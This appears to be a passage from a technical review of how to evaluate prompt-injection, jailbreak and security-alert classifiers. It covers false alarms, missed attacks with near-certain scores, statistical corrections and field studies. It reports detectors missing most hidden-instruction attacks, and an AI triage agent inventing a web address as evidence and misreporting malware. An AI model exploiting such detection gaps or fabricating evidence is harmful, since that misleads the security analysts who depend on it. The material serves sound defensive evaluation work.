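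Some existing detectors raised fewer false alarms. A ProtectAI detector flagged 8.3 percent of the outside prompts and caught 85.8 percent of the attacks in the ordinary test. Meta's Prompt Guard 2 flagged 10.2 percent of the outside prompts but caught only 36.9 percent of the attacks. Another published detector, however, flagged 82.5 percent of the outside prompts. High false positive rates on security-related text are therefore common but not inevitable, although the detectors with the lowest rates also missed more attacks.

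A further test used 250 attacks and 250 harmless texts from each of four specialised fields. DistilBERT caught at least 99 percent of the attacks in medical, legal and financial language but only 43.5 percent of those in the code set. It also flagged about a quarter of the harmless legal texts, with large differences between runs. The word-frequency classifier flagged a quarter of the harmless legal texts too, but it caught 91.6 percent of the attacks in the code set. DistilBERT's average F1 over the four fields, 0.889, obscures both its missed code attacks and its false alarms on legal texts. One language model generated all these attacks, so detection rates could differ for attacks that people write.

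Format also affected false alarms. When the researchers placed harmless prompts from the difficult set inside JSON, a format that software tools often use for their output, DeBERTa-v3 flagged 72 percent of them, compared with 38 percent for the whole set in its original form. The fine-tuned detectors caught nearly 99 percent of attacks in disguised text, but their training data contained the same kinds of disguise, so this result is only weak evidence that they would catch attacks disguised in new ways.

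### Why added harmless examples helped only some cases

An obvious remedy is to train on harmless examples that look suspicious. Shire and Kim added 419 of them and retrained both language models:

| Detector | Specially written prompts flagged, before and after | Outside prompts flagged, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa-v3 | 48.1% → 0.1% | 31.4% → 31.0% |
| DistilBERT | 48.4% → 1.2% | 46.1% → 39.0% |

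With only five runs, DistilBERT's improvement on the outside prompts could be due to chance. The difference probably arose because the added examples resembled the specially written test prompts. The models could learn that this style of writing is harmless without changing how they treated other security-related text. Varying the number of added examples from 100 to 419 made no consistent difference to results on the outside prompts. Examples drawn from the outside sources might work better, but the study did not test this.

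The phrasing and source of the outside prompts both help predict false alarms. DeBERTa-v3 flagged 59.1 percent of prompts phrased like commands or role-play instructions, and 24.7 percent of the others. It flagged 37.0 percent of prompts from LMSYS-Chat-1M, which supplied none of its harmless training examples, compared with 18.3 and 4.7 percent for the two collections that supplied some. A statistical analysis found that phrasing and source each had an effect, and that phrasing had the stronger one. The way the training data was made may also contribute, because a language model had reworded every harmless example taken from the public collections, while the LMSYS prompts are in their users' original words.

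Shire and Kim warn that the rates on the difficult sets show what the detectors are sensitive to and do not predict how often they raise false alarms in use. The false alarm rate in use depends on how much of the harmless traffic concerns security. Suppose DeBERTa-v3 flags 31.4 percent of harmless security-related prompts and 1.2 percent of other harmless prompts. If 2 percent of an application's harmless prompts are security-related, the overall false positive rate is 1.8 percent. If 20 percent are, as might happen with an assistant for software developers, the rate is about 7 percent. For a security team's assistant, it could come close to 31.4 percent.

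### Near-certain scores on missed attacks

Biswas (2026), in *Confidently Wrong*, tested three published detectors, the one from ProtectAI and two sizes of Prompt Guard 2. For each, he set a threshold that flagged 1 percent of 399 harmless prompts in one dataset, then used the same threshold on other data. In each cell below, the first figure is the share of attacks missed and the second is the share of harmless cases flagged:

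| Test data | ProtectAI | Prompt Guard 2, 86M | Prompt Guard 2, 22M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct prompts, used to set the threshold | 55% / 1% | 53% / 1% | 84% / 1% |
| Documents with hidden harmful text | 65% / 40% | 22% / 15% | 90% / 3% |
| Documents with hidden instructions that look harmless | 69% / 40% | 69% / 15% | 97% / 3% |
| Jailbreaks (prompts meant to defeat a model's safety rules) | 14% / 1% | 1% / 17% | 8% / 20% |

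The detectors rarely kept their 1 percent false positive rate on other data. On documents, the ProtectAI detector raised too many false alarms and also missed too many attacks. About two in five of the hidden instructions worked on language models with no other protection, and the detectors missed more than half of the ones that worked.

Biswas emphasises that the detectors were almost certain when they missed an attack. Their average confidence that a missed attack was harmless was between 0.99 and 1.00 on every kind of data. This matters for systems that send only uncertain cases to a second check. However, the consistency is mostly due to the thresholds, which were between 0.004 and 0.028. An attack counts as missed only if it scores below the threshold, so the confidence had to be at least 0.972. The number of real attacks that scored that low is a more useful finding.

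In the paper's test for harmful text hidden in documents, the larger Prompt Guard 2 had a calibration error (the average gap between scores and actual frequencies) of 0.062 overall and 0.907 on the attacks alone. Only 60 of the 838 documents contained attacks, so a useless detector that gave every document a score of 0.07 would have an error near zero overall and 0.93 on the attacks. A detector can therefore have a low overall error and still miss almost every attack. A high error on attacks alone is evidence of poor detection, but not necessarily of wrong probabilities.

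Biswas also prompted a general model with 7 billion parameters to act as a detector, and set its threshold in the same way. It missed 80.5 percent of the hidden instructions that looked harmless, but flagged only 0.1 percent of harmless documents. Its area under the ROC curve was 0.909, so a lower threshold would probably have caught many more attacks with a modest increase in false alarms. ProtectAI's detector had an area of 0.424 on the same data, worse than random guessing, so adjusting its threshold would not have made it useful.

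### Recall at a low false positive rate

The area under the ROC curve is recall averaged over all false positive rates from 0 to 100 percent, so rates below 1 percent contribute at most 0.01 to the area. A detector that caught no attacks until its false positive rate reached 1 percent could still have an area of 0.99.

*Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues, 2026) found large gaps of this kind when it tested four detectors on twelve families of jailbreaks. The detector with the highest average area under the ROC curve, 0.962, caught an average of 17.4 percent of attacks when the threshold allowed 1 percent false alarms. None of the four exceeded 41.6 percent on any of the language models tested. These detectors read the internal activity of the language model they protect, so the figures don't apply directly to small fine-tuned models, but the problem of choosing a threshold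 is the same.

The harmless examples used to set the threshold also made a large difference. The researchers first set it with 200 curated instructions, aiming for a false positive rate of 5 percent. A detector called MTK then flagged between 11.6 and 27.2 percent of prompts from real users, depending on the language model. Resetting the threshold with real users' prompts brought the rate close to 5 percent, but average detection on Llama 2 fell from 96.5 to 57.0 percent.

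MTK caught 11.4 percent of one family of attacks on Llama 2 at a false positive rate of 5.4 percent, and all of them at a rate of 7.6 percent. Two careful evaluators using slightly different thresholds could therefore reach opposite conclusions about the same detector.

MTK compares each prompt with 1,600 reference examples. Tehabsim and colleagues replaced 200 of the malicious examples with ones resembling an attack family that MTK often missed. On Llama 3, detection of that family rose from 0.2 to 100 percent, but average detection of the other eleven fell from 78.5 to 72.7 percent. On Mistral, the same change lowered detection of the targeted family, and average detection of the other eleven fell from 47.2 to 9.5 percent. These results, like those from the added examples in *PIDS-Bench*, are a reason to repeat the whole test after fixing one weakness.

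*Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026) also measures recall at a 1 percent false positive rate. Its researchers chose each threshold on the same harmless cases they used for the evaluation. They acknowledge that this favours the detectors, since a real user would have to choose the threshold in advance. In a set of 585 harmless outputs, such a threshold depends on about six cases.

### Cheap classifiers and a fine-tuned 2B model

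If small language models often learn surface features, a program that uses only those features and needs much less computing power might do as well. Majhi and colleagues compared several such programs with Gemma-2B, a model with about 2 billion parameters that they fine-tuned to detect jailbreaks. In one test, the training and test prompts came from the same nine sources. In another, five of those sources appeared only in the test. Of the simpler programs, LightGBM did best on the first test. It combines many decision trees and works from counts of words and short character sequences.

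| | LightGBM | Fine-tuned Gemma-2B |
|---|---|---|
| F1, same sources | 0.968 | 0.974 |
| F1, new sources | 0.412 | 0.795 |
| Attacks caught, new sources | 26.0% | 66.5% |
| Harmless prompts flagged, new sources (of 100) | 3 | About 21 |
| Cost per million prompts | $2.77 | $13.54 |

The last two counts of flagged prompts follow from the published precision and recall. On familiar sources, the fine-tuned model was only slightly better and cost five times as much, while another simple classifier came within a hundredth of a point for 17 cents per million prompts. On new sources, Gemma-2B caught far more attacks but still missed a third. It also flagged about seven times as many harmless prompts, so some of its advantage may come from flagging more readily. We can't tell from this test, because it has only 100 harmless prompts, all from one source, and F1 is misleading on a set that is 97 percent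 attacks.

Gemma-2B's F1 on the same test rose to 0.997 when its training data covered all nine sources. That data probably included many of the test prompts. A third model, Mamba-130M, scored 0.981 on the new sources, but the researchers used a single version of it for all the tests, so it may also have been trained on those sources.

The ranking reversed on disguised text, where LightGBM had an F1 score of 0.948 and Gemma-2B had 0.687. Gemma-2B, the larger model, was therefore more robust to new sources but less robust to disguised text.

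Majhi and colleagues also combined a low-compute classifier with Mamba-130M, which received only the cases where the first classifier's score was uncertain. On the new sources, the first classifier missed 2,307 attacks, and Mamba-130M caught 397 of them. Most of the others never reached Mamba-130M because the first classifier had scored them as clearly harmless.

### The case for small models

Besides being cheap and keeping confidential data in-house, a small model changes only when the organisation running it decides to change it.

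There is also evidence that specialised training can make up for a model's small size. The CyberPal 2.0 models, which Levi and colleagues built at IBM, have between 4 and 20 billion parameters. In the team's tests, the largest beat OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 at tasks such as matching a reported vulnerability to the general type of weakness behind it. These tasks test security knowledge and reasoning, but they do not measure how many false alarms a model raises on mostly harmless data.

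*Security Document Classification with a Fine-Tuned Local Large Language Model* tests a task closer to a classifier's daily work. Ivan Dobrovolskyi, an independent researcher, fine-tuned the 27-billion-parameter model Qwen 3.5 to sort documents into seven categories, such as credentials, medical records, malicious content and safe documents. The model classified 95.0 percent of 1,000 test documents correctly, while four commercial models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, scored between 75.4 and 79.9 percent. The fine-tuned model wrongly flagged 2.0 percent of the safe documents, compared with 22.4 to 63.2 percent for the commercial models.

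The test favoured the fine-tuned model. Dobrovolskyi designed the categories and created both the synthetic test documents and the training data, more than half of which GPT-4 had generated. The fine-tuned model had trained with the same instructions that the test used, whereas the commercial models were given them for the first time, without prompts adapted to each model. The fairest comparison is with Qwen 3.5 before fine-tuning, which scored 86.3 percent. Fine-tuning therefore added 8.7 points, and the rest of the lead over the commercial models existed before fine-tuning. On malicious documents alone, all four commercial models scored slightly higher than the fine-tuned one, at 96.7 to 100 percent against 95.3.

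A second test used 500 documents from six public sources. Five of these had also supplied training data, though not the same documents, and the author had deliberately kept the sixth, a set of medical transcriptions, out of training:

| Test documents | Fine-tuned model | Same model before fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Five sources also used in training (400 documents) | 97% | 83% |
| Medical transcriptions, not used in training (100 documents) | 82% | 100% |

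Fine-tuning improved classification on familiar sources but worsened it on the unfamiliar one. The model labelled all 18 misclassified transcriptions as personal information, which is also a sensitive category, so a system that only had to separate sensitive documents from safe ones would still have classified them correctly.

Errors in the labels limit how precisely the results can be read. In a sample of 200 documents from both tests, the model and the benchmark disagreed on 25. Two reviewers examined these disagreements and attributed 15 to wrong labels. That is 7.5 percent of the sample, more than the 5 percent error rate reported for the model on the main test.

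The comparison is good evidence that fine-tuning can teach a model one organisation's categories and reduce false alarms on documents like those in its training data. It does not show that a small fine-tuned model is better at detecting attacks in general, or that it would beat the commercial models released since. Some small models did well in AuditBench and ALERT-BENCH without fine-tuning, so an organisation could also use one that way. Testing the model before and after fine-tuning, on at least one source kept out of training, would show whether fine-tuning helps with unfamiliar data or only with data like its training data.

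## Estimating error rates when the truth is unknown

An organisation that uses a classifier on its own alerts has no labels for most of them, and results on other data are a poor substitute. Medical researchers have faced the same problem for decades, because screening tests make mistakes and most people screened never have a definitive examination. Their methods for estimating error rates work reasonably well when the condition is common, but much less well when it is rare.

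### Verification bias

Analysts who investigate only flagged alerts can measure precision but not recall, a problem known as verification bias. Recall calculated from those alerts alone would always be 100 percent, because it would count no missed attacks.

The bias is harder to notice when someone also checks a few closed cases. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* (Cronin and Vickers, 2008) gives an invented example from cancer screening. In it, 500 patients have a scan, and 100 of the scans look abnormal. Doctors biopsy 75 of the patients with abnormal scans and find cancer in 50. They biopsy only 40 of the 400 patients with normal scans and find cancer in 5. Among the patients who had a biopsy, the scan caught 50 of 55 cancers, a recall of 91 percent.

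But the 40 patients represent 400, so the 5 missed cancers represent about 50. The 50 detected cancers represent about 67, because a quarter of the patients with abnormal scans had no biopsy. The correction lowers recall to 67 / (67 + 50), or 57 percent, and raises specificity from 58 to 91 percent.

This correction assumes that only the scan result affected who had a biopsy. A security team would violate that assumption if it reopened closed alerts only after a customer complaint or a warning from another tool. Attacks are probably more common among those alerts than among the other closed alerts, so extrapolating from them would overestimate the number of missed attacks.

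The result also depends heavily on a few cases:

| Cancers found in the 40 patients with normal scans | Corrected recall |
|---|---|
| 5 | 57% |
| 2 | 77% |
| 1 | 87% |
| 0 | 100% |

Cronin and Vickers also simulated screening 5,000 people, of whom about 10 percent received a definitive examination. The true area under the ROC curve was 0.75, but corrected estimates commonly ranged from 0.58 to 0.86. The 95 percent confidence intervals contained the true value in only 77 percent of the simulations. In a real study of cervical cancer screening, the published corrected recall was 100 percent because the researchers had found no missed cases. One missed case would have lowered it to 70 percent.

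### Sampling the cases that a classifier passed

The most direct way to estimate how many cases a classifier missed is to check a random sample of the cases it did not flag. *TensorBound* (2026), a study of software faults, used this method to test its own search for relevant bug reports. The search and later review found 264 reports of the fault. Two people then read 600 of the reports that the initial filter had excluded and found 4 more. At that rate, the search missed about 45 reports in total, which gives a recall of 264 / (264 + 45), or 85 percent. With only four misses in the sample, the true number of missed reports could plausibly be around 100, which would lower recall to about 72 percent.

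*Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* (2026) derives a guaranteed lower limit on recall from random samples of the flagged and unflagged cases. If L is a lower limit on the number of attacks among the flagged cases and U is an upper limit on the number among the unflagged ones, recall is at least L / (L + U). Suppose analysts have confirmed 100 attacks among the flagged alerts, then check 1,000 of the 100,000 unflagged alerts and find none. By the rule of three, up to about 300 attacks could remain among the unflagged alerts, so recall could be as low as 100 / 400, or 25 percent.

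When attacks are rare, even finding one missed attack can take a great deal of work. The table assumes a false positive rate of 1 percent. The first three rows use the network with a million events and 100 attack events a day, and the last uses 1,000 alerts with the 19 percent share of attacks in Microsoft's data:

| Cases and recall | Attacks missed | Cases passed | Random checks for a 95% chance of finding a miss |
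|---|---|---|---|
| Network events, 50% recall | 50 | 989,951 | About 58,000 |
| Network events, 90% recall | 10 | 989,911 | About 256,000 |
| Network events, 99% recall | 1 | 989,902 | About 940,000 |
| Triage alerts, 90% recall | 19 | 821 | About 120 |

At 12 checks an hour, the checks in the second row would take more than 21,000 hours. A team could spread them over several months, but the estimate would then average over any changes in the attacks or the classifier during that time. For triage alerts, 120 checks would take ten hours.

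Sampling suspicious cases more often can reduce the labeling work. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pinterest estimates the share of views that go to rule-breaking content. Each day, Pinterest draws a sample that favors widely viewed items and items with high risk scores. An item that is ten times as likely to be drawn counts a tenth as much in the estimate, which removes the bias. Every item, including those without a score, has some chance of being drawn. A language model then labels the sample, and Pinterest regularly compares its labels with those of human experts.

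The method saves work only if the scores are informative. Biswas found that some prompt-injection detectors give scores close to zero to the attacks they miss. A sample weighted by such a detector's scores would rarely include these attacks, and any it did include would have a large effect on the estimate. Scores from a different kind of detector could work better.

### Error rates from disagreements between detectors

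If several detectors examine the same files, their disagreements contain some information about their errors. *Statistical Estimation of Malware Detection Metrics in the Absence of Ground Truth* (Du, Sun and colleagues, 2018) applied this idea to 9.4 million files from VirusTotal, a service that scans files with many antivirus products. Each file had verdicts from 47 detectors but no independent label.

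They first took a majority vote, counting a file as malicious if at least half of the detectors flagged it. They then compared each detector with the vote to get a rough estimate of its error rates. Because the vote can be wrong, they used these estimates to simulate how often it would be wrong, and then solved equations for the adjusted error rates.

Using all 47 detectors, the researchers estimated that Kaspersky's product flagged 18.6 percent of harmless files and missed 4.3 percent of malicious ones. For Symantec's, the figures were 7.0 and 21.0 percent. No detector had both rates below 10 percent. When the researchers used only four popular products, their estimate of Kaspersky's false positive rate fell to 5.8 percent, so the estimates depend heavily on which detectors are included.

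One of the two assumptions behind the mathematics is that each detector has a fixed chance of wrongly flagging any harmless file and a fixed chance of missing any malicious one. The monthly results cast doubt on this, because Kaspersky's estimated false positive rate was about 40 percent for the files from July. When Du and colleagues randomly varied the error rates in synthetic data to test the assumption, the estimates changed little. But they varied the rates separately for each file and detector, so the test did not include files that are difficult for every detector.

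The more important assumption is that the detectors make their errors independently. Suppose three detectors each miss 200 of 1,000 malicious files and never flag a harmless one. If their errors are independent, the majority vote misses about 104 files. Now suppose two of them use the same technology and miss the same 200 files. These two always determine the vote, so they appear to make no errors. The third detector catches 160 of the 200 files they miss, and all 160 count as false alarms. It also misses 160 of the 800 files they catch. It therefore looks much worse than the other two, although all three have the same true error rates.

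Du and colleagues removed two detectors because another product from the same vendor was already in the data, but they acknowledge that the remaining detectors may not be fully independent. Kaspersky's high estimated false positive rate could therefore be partly due to malware that it caught and most other detectors missed. The researchers checked their method on synthetic data with known answers, but the errors in that data were independent.

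Language models could break the assumption in similar ways. Two classifiers may use the same base model or learn from the same public collection of attacks. Different models can also share errors. In AuditBench, at least four of the five models raised the same 19 false alarms. Agreement between classifiers is therefore weak evidence that they are right, unless there is reason to think they fail in different ways.

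### The Rogan–Gladen correction

In 1978, Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published a way to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. It starts from the share of cases that the test flags, p, which includes both correct detections and false alarms:

p = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for the true rate gives the correction:

true rate = (p + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

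For a security classifier, the true rate is the share of cases that are attacks. The formula requires sensitivity, or recall, as an input, so it can't tell a team how many attacks its classifier misses unless someone has already measured recall on labelled cases. If a classifier flags 2 percent of cases and its sensitivity is 80 percent, the estimate depends on specificity as follows:

| Specificity | Estimated share of attacks |
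|---|---|
| 99.5% | 1.9% |
| 99% | 1.3% |
| 98.5% | 0.6% |
| 98% | 0 |
| 97% | −1.3% |

At 98 percent specificity, false alarms alone would account for all the flagged cases. At 97 percent, they would outnumber the flags the classifier raised, which is impossible, so at least one of the inputs must be wrong. Small labelled sets can't measure specificity precisely enough to avoid this problem. Five false alarms in 500 harmless cases give an estimated specificity of 99 percent, but are compatible with anything from about 97.7 to 99.7 percent. The estimated share of attacks could then be anywhere from zero to 2.1 percent.

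The correction is much more stable for common events. *Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026) applied it to vulnerabilities in skills, which are add-ons for AI agents. The classifier flagged 26.1 percent of the skills. On 200 labelled skills, its sensitivity was 82.5 percent and its specificity 94.2 percent, which gives a corrected rate of 26.5 percent. Lowering the specificity by one percentage point would lower the estimate only to 25.5 percent.

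On the million-event network, a classifier with 99 percent sensitivity and 99 percent specificity flags 1.0098 percent of events. If both error rates are known exactly, the formula correctly estimates 100 attack events a day. But with a measured specificity of 99.1 percent, the estimate is about 1,100, and with 98.9 percent it is negative. An error of 0.1 percentage points in specificity changes the expected number of false alarms by about 1,000 a day, which is ten times the number of attack events.

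*Counting the Uncounted* (2026), which searches police crash reports for cases involving pregnancy, states that when only about one report in a thousand is a real case, the corrected count is meaningless unless specificity is nearly perfect. The study therefore applied the correction only to reports that an initial search had selected, 78 percent of which were real cases. A security team could do the same with pre-filtered alerts, but the estimate would not include attacks that the filter missed.

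Pinterest normally reports its uncorrected figure. Dobi and colleagues recommend applying the correction once the labelling model's false positive rate reaches about a tenth of the measured violation rate.

### Confidence intervals for language-model judges

Researchers have recently applied the correction to language-model judges, which are models that grade the output of other models. The mathematics is the same as for a security classifier, with "correct" and "incorrect" answers in place of attacks and harmless cases. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, add a confidence interval that includes uncertainty about the judge's sensitivity and specificity. Its width depends on the variance of the estimate, which is approximately

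[p(1 − p) / n + (1 − t)² × Sp(1 − Sp) / m₀ + t² × Se(1 − Se) / m₁] / (Se + Sp − 1)²

Here t is the estimated true rate, n is the number of cases the judge labels, and Se and Sp are the judge's sensitivity and specificity, measured on m₁ positive and m₀ negative cases labelled by people. A judge can label very many cases, which makes the first term small. If positives are rare, t² makes the last term small too, and nearly all the remaining uncertainty comes from the estimate of specificity. In the example with 2 percent flagged and 99 percent specificity, estimating the true rate to within a quarter of a percentage point would take nearly 10,000 labelled harmless cases.

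Lee and colleagues simulated a judge with 90 percent sensitivity and 70 percent specificity, using 200 human-labelled cases. Their 95 percent intervals contained the true value about 95 percent of the time, while intervals based on the judge's raw verdicts almost never contained it. They also tested the method on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two models' answers. Their intervals for six models' win rates contained the true value at least 95 percent of the time, but were 18 to 27 percentage points wide.

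A team with human labels could also ignore the judge and calculate the share of positives in the labelled sample. On Chatbot Arena, this simpler estimate had a lower variance than the corrected one for all seven judges that Lee and colleagues examined, but the corrected estimate did better on another benchmark, AlpacaEval. They derive a condition for the judge to help, which is very hard to meet when events are rare. If sensitivity and specificity are equal and 1 percent of cases are positive, both must exceed about 99 percent. If 1 case in 10,000 is positive, both must exceed about 99.99 percent.

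### Prediction-powered inference

An alternative called prediction-powered inference doesn't need separate estimates of sensitivity and specificity. It takes the share of all cases that the model flags and subtracts the model's average overcount, measured in a random sample that people have labelled. Suppose a classifier flags 2.0 percent of all alerts. In the labelled sample, it flags 2.2 percent, but people find that only 1.4 percent are attacks. The overcount is 0.8 percentage points, so the estimated share of attacks among all alerts is 1.2 percent.

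A refined version, PPI++, adjusts how much weight the model's verdicts receive:

estimate = human rate in sample + λ × (model's rate on all cases − model's rate in sample)

With λ = 1, the example again gives 1.2 percent. With λ = 0, the method does not use the model and gives the human figure of 1.4 percent. PPI++ sets λ to minimize the variance, so a poor model receives little weight.

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compared the methods on human preferences between pairs of models, using GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 as judges. Each pair had between 414 and 494 comparisons, and the corrections used a tenth of the human labels. The 90 percent intervals from PPI++ were 27 to 30 percentage points wide on average and contained the true value about as often as they should. Those from the Rogan–Gladen correction were 76 to 96 points wide, too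 wide to rule out much. The judges were only moderately better than guessing, which makes the denominator of the Rogan–Gladen formula small and magnifies any error in the inputs.

PPI++ assumes that the labelled cases are a random sample of the cases of interest. Alerts that analysts investigated because the classifier flagged them are not a random sample, and neither is a test set with extra attacks. Lee and colleagues showed that the Rogan–Gladen correction can still work when the labelled set has a different share of positives than the cases of interest, as long as the judge's sensitivity and specificity stay the same. In their simulations, the same difference biased prediction-powered inference.

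A random sample also contains few attacks when attacks are rare. If 1 event in 10,000 is an attack, a sample of 1,000 events has about a 90 percent chance of containing none. Labels from such a sample contain no information about recall, and PPI++ would set λ to zero and estimate that there are no attacks. Prediction-powered inference uses labels more efficiently, but it still requires finding some attacks first.

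### Error rates borrowed from other data

Reusing old measurements of sensitivity and specificity saves labelling work, but it can make the corrected estimate worse than the raw one. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) examined this with two models' answers to biology questions. Gemma 3 was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5, but in one judge's raw verdicts Gemma was 12.7 points behind. Applying the Rogan–Gladen correction with the same error rates for both models increased that deficit to 33 points. The 95 percent interval for the corrected difference lay entirely on the wrong side of zero.

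The judge was much worse at grading Gemma 3's answers than Qwen 2.5's. Fiedler measures this with Youden's J (sensitivity plus specificity minus 1), which is also the denominator of the Rogan–Gladen formula. J is 0 when the judge can't distinguish the two classes and 1 when it is perfect. It was 0.09 for Gemma 3 and 0.38 for Qwen 2.5. With separate labels for each model, PPI++ correctly put Gemma 3 ahead but overestimated its lead at 14.9 points. Fiedler recommends reporting sensitivity, specificity and J with confidence intervals, and making weaker claims when J is low or varies between the things being compared.

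A security classifier's error rates can vary even more between types of input. At the threshold Biswas used, ProtectAI's detector flagged 1 percent of harmless direct prompts but 40 percent of harmless documents. Someone who corrected the document results using the specificity measured on direct prompts would count most of the false alarms as attacks.

### A quality check that flagged nothing

*Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) compared an automated quality check with human review in a working product, an agent that takes food and drink orders for a coffee brand in Singapore. In one batch of test conversations, people identified nine recurring problems, and the check had caught two. In another batch of 100 conversations, people confirmed 23 defects, but the check flagged nothing.

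When the check flags no cases, p is zero, and the Rogan–Gladen formula gives zero or a negative number whatever the sensitivity and specificity. This result could come from a product with no defects or a check that can't detect them. If the check had flagged 10 percent of conversations, its low recall would imply a true defect rate of roughly 29 to 56 percent. Zhang and colleagues offer this range only as an illustration, because they had not measured specificity and had calculated recall for recurring problems rather than for individual conversations.

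The language model did detect some of the defects. In a set of 220 conversations, it wrote notes about suspected bugs in 125. Of these notes, 114 described problems with order confirmation or the contents of the cart, but the scoring system had no category for such problems, and 113 ended up under "brand voice". None of the notes affected the final check, which failed a conversation only if the agent crashed, gave no response or broke a fixed rule. The low recall therefore reflects the whole system and is weak evidence of how well the model could detect defects with a better design.

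The results come from one product and from generated conversations that included many difficult situations, so recall could be higher with ordinary customers. The human reviewers also missed defects. When two people separately read 80 conversations, one reported defects in 15 and the other in 9, and 8 of these were the same conversations. They disagreed on eight conversations, and in seven of those, one reader had missed a real defect.

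## Records from security teams that use language models

Unlike benchmarks, field records describe classifiers working on real traffic, with attacks at their actual frequency. But these records usually lack ground truth, because teams can't record attacks that nobody found. Checking only flagged cases introduces verification bias, and analysts who read a model's answer before giving their own are not an independent check on it.

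Many field studies describe how people use language models but don't measure how often the models are right. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026), a research review, covers a study of 3,090 queries that 45 analysts at one organisation sent to GPT-4 over ten months. The analysts most often asked what commands meant (31 percent of queries). For *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026), Thurner, Jost and colleagues interviewed 25 practitioners and identified 15 uses. Neither study gives an error rate for the models.

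### An AI companion at a university

*It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Irving and colleagues, 2026) describes a 14-month study in which two of the researchers worked as analysts in a large university's security operations centre. The research team built an agent to take over the repetitive parts of the job. Given a ticket, the record of one alert, the agent checks the outside address against reputation services, searches the logs for the machine involved and looks up its owner. It then drafts a report with a verdict and a recommendation. It runs on the centre's own hardware, mostly with a 30-billion-parameter model, and cannot change anything in the centre's systems.

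Experienced analysts could use the agent during the last four months. The study covers 108 tickets from six analysts, three of whom handled 100 of them. The final report kept at least some of the draft's text in 98 tickets, or 91 percent, but the analyst's verdict matched the agent's in only 72, or 67 percent. The first figure measures how useful the drafts were, and the second measures agreement. The counts below follow from the paper's totals and its record of how analysts edited the drafts:

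| Agent's verdict | Analyst closed as benign | Analyst left uncertain | Analyst closed as malicious | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | 38 | 0 | 0 | 38 |
| Uncertain | 26 | 12 | 2 | 40 |
| Malicious | 7 | 1 | 22 | 30 |
| Total | 71 | 13 | 24 | 108 |

In most of the disagreements, the agent had answered "uncertain". Analysts closed 26 of these tickets as benign, and 15 of the 26 had the same cause, a connection to a Cloudflare service that makes a private machine reachable from the internet. Attackers use this service, but so do students running their own projects. The analysts knew how common it was on their network, while the agent had no way to look that up. The analysts were probably right in most cases, but they relied more on the base rate than on evidence about the particular machine. If one of the 15 had been an attack, no one could tell from the closed ticket.

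Analysts overturned none of the agent's 38 "benign" verdicts. All 38 may have been correct, or analysts may have accepted some mistakes after reading a reassuring draft. Even if analysts had confirmed all 38 independently, the sample is so small that up to about 8 percent of the agent's benign verdicts in general could still be wrong.

Banstola and colleagues acknowledge that the analysts were not independent judges of accuracy, and suggest hiring others to redo some of the tickets. They also note that analysts chose which tickets to give the agent, that its prompts and model changed during the study, and that the researchers had built the system they were assessing. Independent judgments may become harder to get as such tools become more common. In the fifteenth week, analysts ran 65 percent of the centre's tickets through the agent, and one said they no longer worked tickets without it.

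### Seven opposite verdicts

In seven tickets, the agent's verdict was "malicious" but the analyst closed the case as benign. A test that used analysts' decisions as ground truth would count all seven as false positives. The researchers considered only one of them a clear error by the model.

In that case, a Windows machine had contacted a public service that reports a computer's internet address. Some malware does this too, so the alert linked to a page about one such program as background. The agent reported the malware as if someone had found it on the machine, although it had written in its own draft that the logs showed no matching activity there.

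The other six could have been judged either way. Five depended on how much weight to give an address's clean reputation when the traffic matched a known attack pattern. In four of those five, the traffic came from large cloud providers' addresses and the firewall had already blocked it. The agent called the traffic malicious because it matched the pattern, and the analyst closed the ticket because the firewall had stopped it.

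Both verdicts can be right, because the agent judged what the traffic was and the analyst judged whether anyone still needed to act. As at the US supercomputing centre, the numbers depend on what counts as an attack. If all seven tickets are harmless, the agent wrongly called 7 of 71 harmless cases malicious, or 9.9 percent. If the six disputed tickets are attacks, it wrongly called 1 of 65 harmless cases malicious, or 1.5 percent.

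The decisions analysts make when they close tickets would make better labels if analysts recorded separately whether an attack took place and whether it needs a response. Keeping statements of uncertainty in the reports would also help. In 26 tickets, analysts deleted the draft's statement of uncertainty and filed a benign verdict, so anyone who later used those reports as training data would take them for clear-cut cases.

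### Claims without evidence

The researchers also compared the drafts with what the agent's tools had returned and found one invented piece of evidence. In a ticket about the Cloudflare service, the agent flagged a web address as suspicious. The address had the right form for that service, but it didn't appear in the alert or in any search result. The analyst discovered this only by asking where the address had come from. In two other tickets the agent used a tool incorrectly, but those attempts produced visible errors.

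One invention in 108 tickets is a low rate, but the sample is too small for a precise estimate. The count also excludes the malware error, where the evidence was real but belonged to something else. Both mistakes looked like correct statements in the draft.

In the first month analysts had the agent, they were reluctant to accept its written summaries of search results, even correct ones, and only three of the 108 tickets date from that month. The researchers then had the software attach screenshots of the original pages, which the model could not have made up because it handles only text. Analysts kept at least some of the screenshots in 90 percent of later tickets. Screenshots make it easier to confirm that a source contains a fact, but they would not necessarily expose a mistake like the malware one, where the page was genuine but irrelevant.

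### Systems scored against analysts

Some companies treat analysts' decisions as the correct answers on a much larger scale. In *Automated Alert Classification and Triage (AACT)*, Turcotte, Labrèche and Paquette (2025) describe a system used at the security company Sophos. It is a conventional classifier, not a language model. Over six months it processed about 3.1 million alerts and closed 61 percent of them automatically, with a reported false negative rate of 1.36 percent.

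The system predicts whether an analyst would open an investigation. The data it learns from labels every alert that analysts left out of an investigation as benign. If the system closes an alert about a real attack that analysts would also have dismissed, the closure therefore counts as correct. Its inputs include how analysts handled similar past alerts, so if they habitually close one kind of attack, the system will tend to close it too. The 1.36 percent is better evidence of how closely the system copies analysts than of how many attacks it misses.

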